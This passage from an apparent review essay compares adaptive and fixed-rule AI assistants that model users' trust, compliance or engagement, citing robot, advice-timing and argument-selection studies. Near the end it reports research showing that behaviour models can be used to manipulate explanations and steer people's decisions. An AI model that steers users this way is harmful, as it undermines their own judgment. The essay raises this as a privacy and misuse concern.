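Natarajan and colleagues first tested the robot on simulated users. Some had fixed levels of expertise and compliance, while others became more or less compliant depending on how the robot treated them or how well the game went. The robot estimated only compliance, and the researchers varied expertise to see whether the method still worked. The adaptive robot outperformed fixed heuristics and a planner with no user model, especially when users had little expertise. In a separate test with 100 simulated continuations per move, it scored 80 points on the large grid and the planner scored 18. On a four-by-four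 grid, the scores were 47 and 43.

That planner modelled people as responding at random, whereas the adaptive robot modelled them as usually making sensible moves. Much of the robot's advantage could therefore come from a more accurate model of people in general. Testing the robot with the same average compliance estimate for every user, and everything else unchanged, would show how much the individual estimates add.

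The experiment with people had a similar gap. Each of the 25 people in the analysis played two rounds with the adaptive robot, two with a heuristic and two with a robot designed to lower their score. The adaptive robot produced the highest scores, and 68% of participants liked it best, compared with 20% for the heuristic. But the heuristic considered only the user's next move and always intervened in the same way, while the adaptive robot planned further ahead and could vary its interventions. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had shown that the type of intervention alone affected scores. Robots that took control scored highest, although most people liked them least.

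### Choosing which arguments to show

Assistants can also adapt the information they show. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked people to predict someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI that was right 76% or 62% of the time. GPT-4 wrote a short argument about how each fact, such as education or the current charge, might have led to the recommendation. Showing people all the arguments, or a random selection one by one, did not significantly improve their decisions.

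The researchers then trained a model on earlier participants to predict how each argument, and a person's agreement or disagreement with it, would affect the final decision. For each case, the system combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide alone to get a target decision. It valued each argument by

ln(chance of the target decision after the argument / chance before it)

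and also considered which arguments it could show afterwards. If an argument would raise the chance from 50% to 60%, its immediate value is 0.18. The system stopped when no remaining argument was likely to help.

In an experiment with 844 people across the two tasks, those who saw the selected arguments made more accurate decisions and followed wrong recommendations less often than those who saw arguments in random order or in order of each fact's importance to the AI. The advantage remained in a further experiment where everyone saw about the same number of arguments. However, Li and colleagues report that people who saw the selected arguments were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's recommendation on the income task, but not on the reoffending task.

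The system had a target decision for each case, which indicated which recommendations to doubt. This advantage doesn't depend on modelling how people react. In the income task, 66% of the first arguments the system chose supported the AI's recommendation when it matched the target, compared with 5% when it didn't. A fixed rule could use the same target, showing two supporting arguments when the recommendation matched it and two opposing arguments otherwise. The system would have to outperform that rule to show that predicting people's reactions helped.

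The behavioural model also described an average person. It responded to what each participant agreed with but had no parameters specific to individuals. Li and colleagues found that the benefits held across people with different backgrounds and knowledge of AI, so an average model may be good enough for this purpose.

### Adapting by a fixed threshold

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that adapts without a learned model of its user. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, in series of 30 problems. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer if trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if trust was above 8.

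Both kinds of explanation improved decisions at the moments they targeted. In a test with Llama 3.1, a small language model, accuracy at moments of low or high trust rose from 58% to 68%. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Giving supporting explanations every time was less effective and made doctors' decisions worse. A simple threshold can therefore produce a substantial gain. A comparison with an assistant that gave the same number of explanations at random moments would better test whether trust is the right trigger.

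These figures may also be somewhat inaccurate because they compare only moments when trust was low or high. An explanation can change later trust, so the low-trust moments with the adaptive assistant may involve different people and problems from those with the ordinary assistant.

The assistant's decisions about when to act depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would tolerate in daily use. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers. On sessions not used for fitting, the correlation with reported trust was 0.43 for estimates from exponential smoothing and 0.51 for those from a regression. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. A method would score 0.5 if, for example, it found half of those moments and half of the moments it flagged were wrong.

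A better behavioural model might help here, because an assistant needs an estimate of the user's trust to apply the threshold. Applying the same threshold to everyone, but using smoothed trust for some people and a personalised estimate for others, would show how much the model helps.

### When to give advice

An assistant can also adapt by withholding advice. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated a user who pays less attention to an AI that keeps giving unnecessary advice. The user's probability of following advice, called engagement, changes by exponential smoothing with a learning rate of 0.3, moving towards 0 after unnecessary advice and towards 1 after advice that prevents a mistake.

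The simulated user was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, while the AI was always right. Three unnecessary alerts in a row would lower the user's engagement from 0.9 to 0.31. In one run of 100 decisions, 91% were right with a POMDP that estimated engagement, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. Over a larger set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 87%, 84% and 65%.

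The best policy seems to have needed hardly any information about engagement. It gave advice on half of the decisions, and about half of the situations were unfamiliar. Steyvers and Mayer explain that it gave no advice in familiar situations, so a rule of advising only in unfamiliar ones might have scored just as well. When they lowered the user's accuracy in familiar situations to 80%, advising on every decision did as well as the POMDP. The model helped identify which simple rule suited which conditions, but the simulations don't show that an assistant has to track engagement once it has the rule.

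Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, tested a rule for the timing of advice on people. For each case, their system estimates

value of advice = chance of an error without it − chance of an error with it

The rule shows advice in the cases where the advice has the highest value, up to a set limit, and never where the value is negative. In earlier data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. With advice limited to 30% of cases, the rule would have raised accuracy to about 81%. The rule depends on the case and is the same for every user.

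The researchers then compared this rule with letting people decide when to ask for advice. In two tasks, 545 people each judged 20 emails or blurred pictures and received advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. Accuracy was higher with the rule on pictures (80% compared with 77%), but there was no clear difference on emails (82% compared with 83%). The uniform rule therefore did about as well as, or better than, letting people choose, even though people knew how sure they were.

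People followed 85% of the advice on emails when the system chose to show it and 96% when they asked for it. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that unrequested advice is less welcome. Selection could explain some of the gap, because people tend to ask when they have no firm opinion.

### Personalised or uniform assistance

Personalisation helps little when the same assistance suits nearly everyone. Suppose 90% of users do best with short explanations and 10% with long ones, and the wrong kind lowers a person's accuracy by 5 points. Giving everyone short explanations then leaves average accuracy 0.5 points below the best possible, which is the most that any personal model could recover. A model that classified 85% of each group correctly would give 15% of users the wrong kind and leave average accuracy 0.75 points below the best possible, which is worse than no personalisation.

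*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compares online tutoring policies that choose the same help for all students with policies that also consider features such as a student's ability and response time. The uniform policies may achieve similar results and find effective help sooner, because they learn from all students' data together. The outcome was students' learning, not their reliance on AI, but an assistant that adjusts its explanations faces the same trade-off.

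Other results are more favourable to adapting. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos in which a system chose what help to give using reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to good outcomes. People made more accurate decisions with this system than with support that always gave them the answer. The comparison shows a gain from varying the help, but it cannot show how much of that gain came from fitting the help to the individual.

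Personalising help is more worthwhile if people use the same help differently. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that people who over-relied on AI used the same help differently from people who did not. Over-reliance had only marginal correlations with personality, so a few of a person's decisions would probably reveal more about it than a trait questionnaire, as with checking habits.

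### When the assistant changes its user

An adaptive assistant affects the behaviour it predicts. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, report exploratory evidence that people learn to use AI differently depending on the assistance they saw earlier. A model fitted to people who always received explanations may therefore predict behaviour poorly once the assistant starts withholding them.

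Several methods assume that people's reliance on AI does not change with experience. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) presents Modiste, a tool that learns during use which form of support leads each person to the fewest errors. Srinivasan and Thomason object that such learning assumes people's reliance on each form of support is stable, although their trust changes as they use it. Giacchetta and colleagues assume that each decision depends only on the information shown for that case. But if advice appears only on some emails, people may start to treat missing advice as a sign that an email is easy.

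A POMDP can include the effects of the assistant's actions on its user, but only those that the modeller has written into it. Researchers can check for other effects by refitting the model to data from people who have used the adaptive assistant and by occasionally choosing the assistance at random. Without some random choices, a change in the user is hard to tell apart from a change in what the assistant showed them.

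Early errors in the estimate can also prevent their own correction. Suppose an assistant starts its counts of accepted and rejected suggestions at 1 each, and stops making suggestions if the estimated acceptance rate drops below 40%. A bookkeeper who would accept 70% of suggestions has a 30% chance of rejecting the first one. If that happens, the estimate falls to 33%, so the assistant stops making suggestions and gets no further evidence that could correct the estimate.

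Starting counts of 5 and 5, based on earlier users, would keep the estimate at 45% after one rejection. This is partial pooling again, with the same drawback for unusual users. The assistant could also keep making occasional low-risk suggestions to every user. The table-clearing robot's move towards the can served a similar purpose in simulation, because the person's response showed whether the robot had judged their trust correctly.

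### Personal data and steering

The amount of personal data an assistant needs depends on its model of the user. Developers can fit a population-level rule to data from volunteers and then use it without keeping a history of each user. The frozen-lake robot needs a record of its user's responses, though it can start without one. An assistant that estimates skill, trust and over-reliance separately for each kind of task would need a much longer record. At work, that record could show an employer how often someone makes mistakes or fails to check.

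*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) shows that a model that predicts how people respond to an AI can also be used to steer their decisions, whether to help or harm them. Li and colleagues call for strict controls on who can use records of people's interactions with AI, and Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling their trust. A more detailed model therefore has to improve decisions enough to justify the additional data, which is another reason to compare it with a fixed rule.
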